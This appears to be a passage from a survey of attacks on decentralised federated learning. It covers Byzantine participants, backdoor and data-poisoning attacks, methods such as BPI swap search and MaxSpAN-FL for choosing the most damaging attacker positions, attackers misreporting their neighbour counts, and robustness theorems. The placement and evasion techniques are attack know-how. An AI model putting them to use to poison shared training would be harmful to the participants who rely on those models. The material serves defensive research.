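Neither method detects a bad model that the server sends to everyone. Both also assume that the server should send every participant the same model. In multi-task and clustered learning the models are supposed to differ, so a participant, like a peer in decentralised learning, cannot tell a legitimate difference from an attack.

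### Is a server always safer?

The strongest argument from Raynal and colleagues is that an honest server can run any aggregation rule that a peer could, using everyone's updates, and then give everyone the same result. A peer in a sparse network has fewer updates to compare, and each neighbour has more influence. The server also shows participants only the combined model, which makes it harder to cancel one person's contribution. If the server is honest and always available, removing it only adds to what dishonest participants can do.

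Some attacks can still harm more participants when there is a server. A backdoor that gets past the server reaches everyone with the next model, while an attacker with four neighbours can reach only those four directly. Raynal and colleagues compare what attackers are able to do, not how many people a given attack harms.

Their comparison also leaves out the single point of failure, which He and colleagues give as a reason to do without a server. If the server breaks down, training stops for everyone, but a peer network can continue without one of its members as long as the rest remain connected. If an attacker takes over the server, every participant is exposed at once. In peer-network terms, a participant who installs whatever the server sends gives it a mixing weight of 1, whereas a peer under the Metropolis–Hastings rule gives any one neighbour at most half.

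Whether the server or the neighbours pose the greater risk depends on who runs the server. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. Someone with ten neighbours then has just under a 10% chance of having at least one dishonest neighbour. Few people would knowingly join a federated system whose server had a 10% chance of being dishonest. The two risks are not equivalent, though, because a dishonest server would have complete control over their models and a single dishonest neighbour among ten would not.

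A company that trains a keyboard model on its customers' phones already controls the software on those phones. Removing the server would therefore protect the customers little from the company, and it would expose them to one another. Competing banks may have no operator that they all trust, so the honest server in Raynal and colleagues' comparison may not be an option for them.

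## What makes one participant more exposed than another, and does the damage spread?

The same attacker can be a serious threat to one participant and almost none to another. Raynal and colleagues explain this mainly by the number of neighbours, because each update counts for more when a participant averages fewer of them. Weights, position and data also matter. Harm can reach even participants that have no link to an attacker.

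### Few neighbours

To test their explanation, Raynal and colleagues had eight honest participants and one attacker train with plain averaging. The attacker used dissensus and kept the same number of links throughout. The participants started in a ring. The researchers then added links among the honest ones until each had four honest neighbours, and finally until each was linked to all the others. The consensus distance was largest in the ring and smallest when the honest participants were fully connected.

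More honest links therefore kept the models closer together, possibly because they let the honest participants that the attacker could not reach agree with one another faster. The links probably did not help by reducing the attacker's weight. A dissensus attacker divides its message by the receiver's Byzantine weight, so under plain averaging a smaller weight only leads to a larger message.

The attacker's weight matters when something limits its messages, such as self-centred clipping. An attacker may also limit them itself, by holding back to avoid attention or by following the protocol and poisoning only its training data.

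Having few neighbours is also a gamble. Suppose a tenth of all participants are dishonest, links form at random, and everyone uses equal weights.

| | Two neighbours | Ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having no dishonest neighbour | 81% | 35% |
| Average Byzantine weight | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Chance of a Byzantine weight of at least 1/3 | 19% | 1.3% |

The average Byzantine weight is about the same for a participant with two neighbours as for one with ten. A participant with two neighbours usually escapes direct attack, but it is very exposed if one of them is dishonest. Under plain averaging, one dishonest neighbour is enough to take over a model, so having ten neighbours is worse than having two. With clipping, having ten is better if the priority is to limit the worst-case damage.

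Lost messages can also leave a participant with fewer updates to average. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, simulated failures in which each participant missed up to six of its neighbours' updates. These failures made the backdoor more effective while the models were still fairly inaccurate, but made no difference once the models had learned the task.

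### How participants set the weights

Suppose a victim has two neighbours. One is honest and also has two neighbours, and the other is an attacker with nine. The victim's weights depend on the rule it uses.

| Rule | Attacker | Honest neighbour | Victim's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, attacker reports nine neighbours | 1/10 | 1/3 | 17/30 |
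| Metropolis–Hastings, attacker reports two or fewer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fixed weight, with a public maximum of nine neighbours | 1/10 | 1/10 | 8/10 |

The Metropolis–Hastings rule protects the victim here because it gives less weight to a well-connected neighbour, but only if the attacker reports its number of neighbours truthfully. If the attacker declares two neighbours instead of nine, its weight returns to one third.

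He and colleagues also describe the fixed weight in the last row. Each neighbour gets 1/(d_max + 1), where d_max is a publicly known limit on anyone's number of neighbours, such as the number of connections a Bluetooth device can hold. An attacker cannot change that limit. But the honest neighbour also gets a weight of only a tenth, so the victim learns slowly from others.

With a clipping radius of 2, an attacker whose message has a weight of 1/10 can move the victim by at most 0.2 per round, compared with 0.67 for a weight of 1/3. Under plain averaging, a lower weight only makes the attack more conspicuous, because the attacker must shift its message by 10 instead of 3 to shift the victim's average by 1.

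### Bridges and narrow data

Byzantine weight measures how hard an attacker can push a participant, but not how much that participant depends on the updates the attacker cancels.

In the dumbbell experiment of He and colleagues, the two groups of ten held different digits, so each group learned about the other's digits only through the participant at its end of the bridge. That participant has ten honest neighbours. If an attacker joins as the eleventh neighbour and has at most eleven links, the Metropolis–Hastings rule gives each neighbour a weight of 1/12.

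The attacker can then ignore the nine neighbours in the participant's own group and cancel only the pull of the neighbour across the bridge. Self-centred clipping does not help, because it shortens that pull and the attacker's opposite pull equally, so they still cancel. The participant stops learning about the other group's digits, and so do the other nine members of its group, although their Byzantine weight is zero.

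Clipping fails in the same way for a participant with one honest neighbour and one attacker of equal weight. It protects better when the updates from several honest neighbours move the participant's model in the same direction. Protection therefore depends on how many neighbours provide the information a participant needs. A participant with ten neighbours may still depend on one of them for information about a rare disease or a minority language.

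Uneven data can also make a whole network easier to attack. Syros and colleagues found that their backdoor attack succeeded more often when they divided images of handwritten digits more unevenly among participants. They suggest that with more uneven data, fewer honest participants had enough correctly labelled examples of each digit, so the attackers' exaggerated updates outweighed the honest ones.

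### How harm travels from neighbour to neighbour

Harm to one participant can spoil the models of others, as it did in He and colleagues' ring experiment. Gabrielli and Tolomei developed a way to calculate how far an attacker's influence spreads, which they call Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI).

Suppose every attacker adds the same push to the model it sends in each round, and everyone uses plain averaging. After one round, the attack has moved each honest participant's model by the push times that participant's Byzantine weight. The product W · 1_B lists the Byzantine weights, where the mixing matrix W is a table of all the mixing weights and 1_B is a column with a 1 for each attacker and a 0 for everyone else.

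In the next round participants average again, which carries the first push one link further. That part is now W² · 1_B. The attackers also add a fresh push, which contributes another W · 1_B. After T rounds the total is

(W + W² + … + W^T) · 1_B

BPI is the average of this total over the honest participants. With T = 1, it is the average Byzantine weight. Calculating it requires the network, the weights and the number of rounds, but no training.

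For example, take five participants in a line, A to E. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule every link has a weight of 1/3. If C is the attacker, three rounds give these exposures:

| | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From W | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| From W² | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| From W³ | 4/27 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/27 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

BPI, the average of the four totals, is 0.52. If C adds 10 to its model in every round, A's model has moved by about 2.6 after three rounds, even though A has no link to C.

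The calculation ignores local training, which can undo some of the harm at each step. As a simple model, suppose a very long line of participants contains one attacker that always sends 1, while everyone else's data favour 0. If each honest participant trains a tenth of the way back to 0 before every exchange, the model next to the attacker settles at 0.63 and the next three along the line at 0.36, 0.20 and 0.11. If each trains only a hundredth of the way back, the same four models settle at 0.85, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.50.

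A backdoor should be closer to the second case, because the honest participants' data contain no examples of the trigger, so training on that data does little to remove it. It still fades with distance. When Gabrielli and Tolomei put one attacker in a ring, the backdoor survived for only a few links. In their other networks, however, it often worked on participants with no link to any attacker, which had picked it up from honest neighbours.

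### Searching for the most damaging positions

An attacker that can compromise a fixed number of participants wants the set with the highest BPI. Choosing five participants out of 50 gives 2,118,760 possible sets, and the number grows quickly in larger networks. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore use two shortcuts.

Their greedy search adds one attacker at a time, always the one that raises BPI the most. In the line of five, the best single position is C, with a BPI of 0.52, just ahead of B and D with 0.51. The best second attacker to add to C is A or E, which raises BPI to 0.95.

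The swap search starts from the greedy result and swaps one attacker for one honest participant at a time, as long as this helps. Starting from A and C, it replaces C with D, which gives 1.09, and then A with B, which gives 1.21. No further swap improves on B and D. The greedy search could not find this pair because it had picked C and could not remove it.

Both searches are fast. For five attackers among 50 participants, the greedy search calculates BPI 240 times, and each pass of the swap search calculates it another 225 times.

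B and D also separate A, C and E from one another. The threat model of He and colleagues rules out such positions, but BPI does not. BPI also takes the mixing weights as given, so it doesn't account for attackers that lie about their number of neighbours. If an attacker had nine neighbours, each with two neighbours of its own, it would receive a combined weight of 0.9 if it were truthful and 3 if it claimed to have only two neighbours.

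### Well-connected or spread out?

Before BPI, researchers mostly chose attackers' positions by rules of thumb, such as compromising the participants with the most connections. Syros and colleagues tested this with three attackers among 60 participants, comparing random positions with those chosen by several measures of importance, including the number of neighbours and PageRank, Google's score for ranking web pages. By the time the models classified 90% to 93% of ordinary images correctly, the backdoor worked about twice as often from well-connected positions as from random ones. Once accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor almost always worked wherever the attackers were, so their position mainly affected how quickly it took hold.

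The attack worked almost as well when the attackers could see only part of the network. By the end of training, the backdoor worked 98% of the time when they could see a fifth of the participants, and 99% of the time when they could see all of them.

Syros and colleagues also found that scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links, were the most vulnerable, which they attribute to the hubs. But participants in their scale-free network also had more neighbours on average (19, compared with 12 and 5.5 in the other two types), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs.

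*Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on hubs because it compares different attacker positions within the same type of network. In gossip learning, a participant sends all or part of its model to one neighbour at a time instead of exchanging models with all its neighbours every round. With 45 attackers among 150 participants, moving the attackers from random positions to the best-connected ones raised the backdoor's success by an average of 48 percentage points in networks with a few large hubs. The same change raised success by only 1 point in small-world networks, where participants have similar numbers of neighbours.

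The hubs also made the attack easier to notice. In the networks with large hubs, the honest participants' accuracy on ordinary images was 38 points lower than with randomly placed attackers.

But well-connected participants often share neighbours, so attackers at several hubs may reach the same participants. In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) tried spreading the attackers out instead. Their method, MaxSpAN-FL, draws a region of nearby participants around each possible position. With five attackers among 25 participants, each region covers about five participants. The method picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the participant whose region overlaps least with the regions of those already chosen. An extended version also lets attackers move to a better-connected neighbour.

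The researchers tested MaxSpAN-FL and its extended version on networks in which participants sit at random points in a square and connect to others nearby. The attackers trained on distorted images of clothing. After 100 rounds, the honest participants' accuracy was 20.6% with MaxSpAN-FL and 19.9% with the extended version. Choosing attackers at random did nearly as much damage, leaving accuracy at 21.4%. Choosing them by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for participants whose neighbours also score highly, did less damage, leaving accuracy at 34.3%. The most central participants in such a network tend to be close together, so much of the network was far from any attacker.

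In networks with hubs the order was reversed, although the differences were small. Accuracy was 19.3% with central attackers, 20.4% with the extended version of MaxSpAN-FL and 21.1% with randomly placed attackers. When links and participants failed during training, randomly placed attackers often did the most damage in these networks, because the other attackers' positions had been chosen before the failures changed the network.

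Piaseczny and colleagues also argue theoretically that eigenvector centrality is a poor guide, but their argument assumes that every participant has the same number of neighbours. In such a network everyone has the same eigenvector centrality, so there are no central participants to choose, and their experiments are better evidence than this argument.

### What BPI adds

Gabrielli and Tolomei compared these rules of thumb with BPI on six types of network. Each network had 50 participants, five of them attackers, and an average of four to five neighbours per participant, so differences in density could explain little of the results. Training ran for 30 rounds on MNIST with Metropolis–Hastings weights and plain averaging, and every participant held a random sample of the data. The researchers repeated each test five times.

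For the backdoor, the attackers added a small white square to a fifth of their images and labelled those images as zeros. The table shows the percentage of the time the trigger worked on honest participants' models.

| Network | Random | Most neighbours | MaxSpAN-FL | BPI, swap search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tight groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (ten tight groups, more links between them) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
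| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Five communities with some hubs | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core–periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Random points, nearby ones linked | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

The core–periphery network has ten densely linked participants in the middle and 40 sparsely linked ones around them. Most randomly chosen attackers are among the outer 40, where they directly influence few others. This explains why random positions did so badly in this network and why the swap search more than tripled the backdoor's success.

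Position mattered much less in the two networks made of ten tight groups, because their participants all have similar positions. Choosing the participants with the most neighbours did well in networks with hubs but slightly worse than choosing at random in the three without them. MaxSpAN-FL showed roughly the opposite pattern. BPI did well in every network because it accounts for both each attacker's reach and the overlap between attackers. The greedy search came within four points of the swap search in every network.

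In the networks with hubs, the swap search has a clear advantage over random positions, but its advantage over picking the best-connected participants is less certain. In the scale-free network, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the swap search runs from about 49% to 70%, which just includes the 49.6% result for the best-connected participants.

Position made much less difference to the fixed-direction attack on accuracy. Averaged over the six networks, attackers at random positions did about three quarters as much damage as attackers at positions found by the swap search. A strong enough attack of this kind apparently does considerable damage from almost any position, whereas a backdoor depends more on a good one. Choosing positions with the guidance of BPI also made a backdoor much more successful against one robust rule, BALANCE.

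These experiments used IID data, and BPI does not account for which participants hold which data. If each participant's data covers only a few classes, an attacker connected to the only participant with a rare class might do more harm than an attacker at a hub.

### Placing an attacker to harm one participant

All these methods are designed to maximise the average harm to honest participants. Harming one chosen participant is a different problem, and the best position to attack from may also differ.

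BPI can be adapted by using the victim's own exposure instead of the average. In the line of five, C is the best position for a single attacker to affect the whole network, but an attacker there gives A an exposure of only 0.26 over three rounds. An attacker at B would give A an exposure of 1.00.

The Metropolis–Hastings rule increases this conflict. A truthful attacker with nine neighbours, none better connected than itself, receives a weight of 1/10 from each, or 0.9 in total. An attacker with two neighbours, each of which also has two, receives 1/3 from each, or only 0.67 in total. A hub therefore lets an attacker affect many participants slightly, but a position among sparsely connected participants is better for affecting one of them strongly.

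As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that chose an attacker's position to harm one particular participant. Syros and colleagues mention attacks on a particular participant as future work. Raynal and colleagues attacked a single victim but did not choose the attacker's position for that purpose.

Such a study would also have to consider which updates the attacker can see, since the sandtrap relies on those of all the victim's honest neighbours. An attacker that is one of the victim's two neighbours needs two links, one to the victim and one to the other neighbour, but it needs ten links if the victim has ten neighbours.

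## Is a network only as robust as its most exposed participant?

Raynal and colleagues conclude that training without a server is "only as robust as its least protected user". They reason that participants with few neighbours are easier to harm and that an attacker can choose its victim. They did not compare well and poorly protected participants to test this.

Whether a network is only as robust as its most exposed participant depends on what "robust" means. It could mean that a guarantee holds for every participant, or that participants do well on average. The claim could also be that poor protection of one participant harms the others, which would be much more worrying for them.

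### Promises and averages

If a network's designers promise every participant a model with at least 80% accuracy, a single model below 80% breaks the promise. The most they can promise is the accuracy of the worst-off participant, so in this sense a network is, by definition, only as robust as its most exposed participant. The designers can't use this definition to predict who that participant will be or how badly they will do. Both depend partly on where the attackers are, which the designers usually don't know when they make the promise.

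Average accuracy can stay high even when one participant's model has lost most of its accuracy. If 99 participants have 90% accuracy and one has 10%, the average is 89.2%. Whether the average or the lowest accuracy matters more depends on the purpose of the training. If the participants want one good model to publish, they can use any of the 99. But if a hundred hospitals each want to use their own copy, the lowest accuracy matters, because one hospital would be treating patients with a model that is only 10% accurate.

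### What the clipping theorems guarantee

He and colleagues proved two main guarantees for self-centred clipping, and both depend on the largest Byzantine weight δ_max and the spectral gap γ. Their Theorem I covers a single exchange. Suppose that beforehand the honest models' average squared distance from their mean is at most ρ². With a suitable clipping radius, their average squared distance from that same mean is afterwards at most

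(1 − γ + c · √δ_max)² · ρ²

where c is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. Good connections make the factor in brackets smaller and attackers make it larger. Without attackers it is 1 − γ, as in ordinary averaging. If c · √δ_max is greater than γ, the factor exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees that the exchange brings the models closer to the original mean.

Their Theorem III covers training as a whole. It measures error by the squared length of the gradient at the mean honest model, which is zero when no small step would improve that model. With enough training, this error falls to about

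δ_max · ζ² / γ²

on average over the rounds, where ζ² measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ because their data differ. The theorem requires δ_max to be small compared with γ². Within that range, doubling the largest Byzantine weight doubles the bound on the error of the shared result, even if only one participant is so exposed. Halving γ quadruples it. With IID data, ζ is zero and so is the bound.

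These are upper limits, so they don't show that one exposed participant does that much harm. They also apply only to averages, so after a single exchange one participant may be much further from the mean than the others.

The guarantee is stronger over a long training run because Theorem III also limits the average squared distance between the honest models and their mean, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. With 100 honest participants, one model's squared distance can be at most 100 times the average. Where the theorem applies, each honest model's distance therefore shrinks towards zero too, so no honest participant can stay isolated permanently.

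The sandtrap experiment, in which the victim stayed isolated even with the ideal radius, seems to contradict this, but the theorem probably doesn't cover it. On the dumbbell, the attacker had a weight of 1/6, so δ_max was about 0.17, while γ² was only about 0.004. On the torus, δ_max was 0.2 and γ was no more than 0.4, so even with c = 1 the factor in Theorem I would be about 1.05, and the theorem would guarantee no progress. Raynal and colleagues present the sandtrap as a success against a rule with a proof of robustness, and say that their set-up met the rule's assumptions about the graph. It apparently did not meet the further condition that attackers have little weight compared with the network's connectivity. This is a serious limitation of the theorem, since one attacker among nine participants is not an extreme case.

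### Could an average replace the maximum?

Suppose that nine honest participants each have a Byzantine weight of 0.02 and one has a weight of 0.4. The maximum weight is 0.4 and the mean is 0.058. If γ is 0.5 and c is 1, the limit in Theorem I is 1.28 times the original disagreement, so the theorem does not guarantee that disagreement shrinks. If the theorem could use the mean instead of the maximum, the limit would be 0.55 times the original disagreement, which would guarantee that one exchange removes almost half of it.

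He and colleagues believe that an average of the Byzantine weights, possibly weighted, could replace the maximum. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof. Their experiments can't settle the question either. In their test with four honest participants, only the two in the middle had Byzantine neighbours. If both gave those neighbours the same weight, the mean was always half the maximum, so it would have explained the results equally well.

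The closest result is from an earlier paper by Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*. One of its methods gives all participants the same clipping radius, based partly on the total number of links to attackers. They prove that the total squared distance between the honest models and the correct average never increases. But the result covers averaging, not training, and participants must coordinate to set the radius. The network must also meet a demanding condition on how much the attackers can disturb it. For models with many parameters, their proof shows that a fully linked network meets this condition if it has more than 500 honest participants, each linked to five attackers.

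Gaucher and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the shared radius also does not guarantee that everyone benefits. In a small version, nine honest participants hold 0 and a tenth, K, holds 1. K has three honest neighbours and no Byzantine ones. Elsewhere in the network, attackers have four links to honest participants and send 0 along all of them.

To be safe, the method must shorten at least as many differences as there are links to attackers, here four. But only three differences, those between K and its neighbours, are above zero. The shared radius therefore falls to zero in every round, so K's exchanges have no effect and K learns nothing from the others. The theorem still holds, because the total error never rises.

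K's Byzantine weight is zero, yet the attackers isolate it by sending everyone the same unremarkable number. So a participant can be the worst off without being the most exposed by the usual measure. The paper also has a method in which each participant sets its own radius. This method does guarantee agreement, but only under conditions that depend on the largest number of Byzantine neighbours any honest participant has, so the guarantee again depends on the most exposed participant.

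### When the weak point is a link

In some networks, training can fail even when every participant is well protected by the usual measures. He and colleagues prove this with a dumbbell network, in which a bridge joins two groups, A and B. One attacker is linked to the participant at each end of the bridge.

The honest participants want to find the average of their starting values, and everyone in A holds 0. There are two possible worlds:

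- Everyone in B also holds 0. The attacker pretends to belong to another group just like B, whose members all hold 1. The correct average is 0.
- Everyone in B holds 1. The attacker pretends to belong to a group whose members all hold 0. The correct average is 0.5.

In both worlds, A seems to have links to one group that holds 0 and another that holds 1. Its members can't tell which group is real, so they must give the same answer in both worlds. If they answer 0, they are wrong by 0.5 in the second world. If they answer 0.25, they are wrong by 0.25 in both, and no method can guarantee a smaller error.

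With 100 participants in each group, the attacker controls two of about 9,900 links. The participants at the ends of the bridge have 101 neighbours each, more than anyone else, so by the reasoning of Raynal and colleagues they would be the best protected in the network. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, their Byzantine weight is about 0.01, and everyone else's is zero.

The weakness shows up in the spectral gap γ, which is about 0.0002. The theorems use γ as well as δ_max because a guarantee based only on the least protected participant would be far too optimistic for a network like this one.

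### Networks that can afford to ignore neighbours

Control theorists studied a similar problem before decentralised learning became popular. They wanted networks of sensors or robots to agree on a number even if some members were faulty. In one simple method, a form of trimmed mean, each participant discards the F largest and F smallest values it receives. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) analyses a rule of this kind, called W-MSR, for networks where no honest participant has more than F dishonest neighbours.

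Discarding values can cut off useful information, so the network needs spare links in the right places. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) measures this with r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of participants, at least one group contains someone with r or more neighbours outside that group. This means that two such groups can't both be closed to outside information.

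W-MSR brings all honest participants to the same value if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), their values also stay within the range of the honest starting values, even if attackers send different messages to different neighbours.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use r-robustness to design networks of language models that check one another's answers. They state that if every participant ignores up to k of its neighbours, r falls by at most k. This helps to explain the number 2F + 1, because a (2F + 1)-robust network remains at least 1-robust after each participant discards up to 2F values, which is enough for information from at least one participant to reach all the others.

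Ten participants who are all linked to one another form a 5-robust network, so W-MSR can tolerate two dishonest neighbours per participant. But many links alone are not enough. Suppose a network has two groups of ten. Each participant is linked to everyone else in their own group and to one partner in the other. An attacker would have to remove at least ten participants to split this network in two.

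However, if one group holds 0 and the other holds 1, the groups never agree under W-MSR with F = 1, even though every participant is honest. Each participant receives nine copies of its own group's value and one different value from its partner, which it discards. The network is only 1-robust, because no participant has more than one neighbour outside its own group.

One participant can also determine r for the whole network, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, everyone in an r-robust network must have at least r neighbours. A fully linked network of 100 is 50-robust, enough for F = 24. If a newcomer joins with a single link, r drops to 1 and the guarantee no longer covers even one dishonest neighbour. By this measure, the network is only as robust as its least connected member. The other 100 are not necessarily in more danger, though, since the guarantee fails only because it has to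 include the newcomer.

### How many Byzantine neighbours are too many?

A method's breakdown point is the number of attackers beyond which it can no longer guarantee any improvement. In a fully linked network, the best possible breakdown point is one third of all participants. For sparser networks, Gaucher and colleagues derived a limit that depends on two numbers. The first, b, is the largest total weight of Byzantine links at any honest participant, or the largest number of Byzantine neighbours if every link has a weight of 1. The second is the algebraic connectivity μ, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the honest network's Laplacian. μ is small if the network has a bottleneck.

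They count a method as robust if it always brings the honest models closer, on average, to their mean before the exchange. If 2b is at least as large as μ, no method can guarantee this for every network with those values of b and μ. Their rule, CS+, guarantees it if 4b is less than μ. In a fully linked network, that allows just under a fifth of all participants to be Byzantine.

The table applies these limits to networks of 20 honest participants in which each link has a weight of 1. The last two columns give the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest participant can have.

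| Honest network | μ | Not ruled out for every method | Guaranteed for CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of ten, joined by one link | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of ten, one partner each in the other group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of ten, five partners each in the other group | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone linked | 20 | 9 | 4 |

In the 2024 version, Gaucher and colleagues base a proof on the network where each participant has one partner in the other group. They add a third group of ten that looks like the others but consists entirely of attackers. Each honest participant then has nine neighbours in its own group, one in the other honest group and one attacker. No method can guarantee an improvement, even though ten of these eleven neighbours are honest.

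The reason is similar to the one in the two-worlds proof. Suppose the members of one honest group hold 0, their partners in a second group hold 1 and their partners in a third hold −1. The first group knows that one of the other two is dishonest, but not which. The correct average is therefore either 0.5 or −0.5, and any step the first group takes towards one moves it away from the other. Adding members to each group doesn't help, because the extra neighbours only repeat values the group already has.

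Gaucher and colleagues stress that a network with 2b ≥ μ can't be proved safe from b and μ alone, though it won't necessarily fail. An analysis that used other features of a particular network might show that it tolerates more attackers. The paper leaves open how its limit relates to r-robustness.

Since b is a maximum, the most exposed participant determines it, even though the measure of success is an average.

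### Does one weak participant bring down the others?

Some experiments suggest that one exposed participant can limit the whole network's robustness. In the ring experiment by He and colleagues, adding one attacker next to one participant made training fail for everyone under two robust aggregation rules. But the other participants already had as many Byzantine neighbours as honest ones, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the others are well protected.

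Gava, Vékássy and colleagues (2023), in *Community Consensus*, proved that a well-connected community can reach agreement whatever happens elsewhere, even if the network as a whole is too poorly connected for everyone to agree. The result applies when each participant repeatedly averages its own value with the median of its neighbours' values. If the community contains f dishonest members and no member has more than k neighbours outside it, every member needs at least 2f + k + 1 neighbours inside it. The community must also meet a connectivity condition similar to r-robustness.

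The 100 fully linked participants in the earlier example meet both conditions after the newcomer joins, even if as many as 48 of them are dishonest. The newcomer may end up with a bad value, but it can't stop the others from agreeing.

The proof assumes that each dishonest participant sends the same value to everyone in a given round, and the result does not hold for inconsistent updates, where different recipients get different values. Suppose 11 participants are all linked to one another and four are dishonest, which the theorem allows. Four honest participants hold 0 and three hold 1. If the attackers always send 0 to those who hold 0 and 1 to those who hold 1, every honest participant's median equals its own value, so none of them ever changes its value.

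A different argument does cover inconsistent updates. A Byzantine participant may send anything, so any theorem that guarantees protection against Byzantine participants also covers an honest participant whose model attackers have ruined, if we count that participant as one more attacker.

Suppose ten honest participants are all connected to one another by links of weight 1. One of them, X, also has five Byzantine neighbours, and the others have none. Then b is 5 and μ is 10, which is the limit at which no method can offer a guarantee. If the other nine count X as Byzantine, b falls to 1 and μ only to 9. CS+ then works if each of the nine sets it to expect one Byzantine neighbour. After one exchange, the average squared distance of their values from their original mean is at most 44% of what it was, whatever X sends. Repeated exchanges bring the nine into agreement, though attackers may gradually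 shift the value they agree on.

So one very exposed participant, X, need not compromise the rest if they are well connected without it and their method can tolerate one more Byzantine neighbour. But this protection doesn't extend to X, and X's data no longer counts as part of what the network should learn. If X is the only hospital with data on a rare disease, the others may agree on a model that can't recognise that disease.

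The argument also fails if X is a bridge, because removing X then splits the honest network in two, μ drops to zero, and the network as a whole has no guarantee. The participants in each part may still agree with one another, but they can't rely on learning from the other part. In the dumbbell version of the sandtrap, the victim was such a bridge, and both groups did worse once it was isolated. So the participants whose failure can do the most harm to others don't always have the largest Byzantine weight.

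### When plain averaging does better

In all the results above, attackers can send false values. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* considers a much weaker attacker, a participant whose training data carry the wrong labels but who otherwise follows the protocol, sending the same model to all its neighbours and averaging correctly. Against such attackers, plain weighted averaging can work better than robust rules.

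This can happen when honest participants' data differ a lot and the local contamination rate, the largest share of poisoned participants around any honest one, is higher than the share in the network as a whole. With very varied data, the error of plain averaging is proportional to the square of the overall share. The error of the best robust rules in the comparison is proportional to the square of the local rate. (The proof that robust rules can't do better covers rules such as the trimmed mean, but not self-centred clipping.)

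Plain averaging has this advantage because the weights given to each participant's model, including the weight from its owner, add up to 1 across the network. Averaging therefore mixes the models without changing their overall mean. If one of ten participants trains on bad data, its training steps make up a tenth of that mean, wherever it is in the network. With a robust rule, each participant instead makes its own judgement about its neighbours' models. The poisoned neighbour may be one of very few, and an honest neighbour with unusual data may look suspicious.

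In the paper's fan network, nine honest participants form a line and one poisoned participant is linked to all of them, so the overall poisoned share is a tenth. A participant at the end of the line has only its own model, one honest neighbour's and the poisoned one, so the local rate is a third. The square of the local rate is about 11 times the square of the overall share. In a second network, made of two tightly linked groups, the overall share is a tenth and the local rate is a ninth, so plain averaging has little advantage in theory.

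The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The poisoned participant reversed its labels so that, for example, a 0 became a 9. When each participant held different classes, plain averaging was the most accurate rule on the fan and among the best on the network of two groups. It was also the most accurate on a line where the poisoned participant separated the honest ones into two parts. On that line, a robust rule that discounts the poisoned participant also discounts the information that participant passes on from the other side. With IID data, plain averaging had no such advantage, and some robust rules did better on the fan.

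The paper also proves a limit on how far the worst-off honest participant's model can be from the average, and this limit shrinks as training continues. So against mislabelled data, plain averaging can come close to guaranteeing everyone a level of error that doesn't depend on who is most exposed.

None of this applies to an attacker who writes a separate message for each victim. The proof assumes that a poisoned participant takes training steps of limited size and passes on an honest average of the models it receives. A sandtrap attacker does neither, so its small share of the network does not limit the harm it can do. A participant that switches to plain averaging out of concern about mislabelled data gives up its protection against this attack.

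## Do robust aggregation rules protect a chosen victim?

To protect itself from messages written specially for it, a participant needs a rule that rejects or limits what its neighbours send. Raynal and Troncoso (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) argue that such rules cannot block attackers without also blocking what the participant joined to learn. If they are right, the participants that need others most are the easiest to deceive, however many neighbours they have. Their theorems don't fully establish this, but several of the rules in use have gaps that an attacker targeting one victim could exploit.

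### What a perfect filter would need to know

Raynal and Troncoso divide most robust rules into two families. Distance-based rules measure how far an update lies from a reference point. That point is the receiver's own model in self-centred clipping, and it depends on the other participants' updates in Multi-Krum. RoFL, a rule for servers, limits the length of every update, so its reference point is zero. Behaviour-based rules assess an update by the errors it makes on data.

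Two games, in the style of cryptographic proofs, can be used to work out how much a participant must know to filter updates correctly. In one, the detection game, the participant receives an update and has to say whether it is honest or malicious. It may use its own data and any other information the protocol gives it. An advantage of 1 means the participant is always right.

In the learning game, a participant has only its own data and must produce a model whose loss on the whole task is within ε of the best possible. Raynal and Troncoso define a participant's learning potential as the difference between how well it does in this game with everyone's data and how well it does with its own. They measure this in their experiments as a difference in accuracy. A participant that has seen only the digits 0 to 4 gets at most about 50% right alone, so if a model trained on everyone's data gets 98%,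 the participant's learning potential is at least about 48 points. A participant that already reaches 97% alone has a learning potential of 1 point.

Under their theorem on distance-based rules, a participant with an advantage of 1 in the detection game also wins the learning game for every ε. In the proof sketch, a participant that always classifies updates correctly must know a reference point and a distance from it within which every update is good and beyond which every update is bad. It could then search the space within that distance by itself and build a good model from what it found, so it has nothing to learn from its neighbours. The search might take absurdly long, but the argument ignores computing time.

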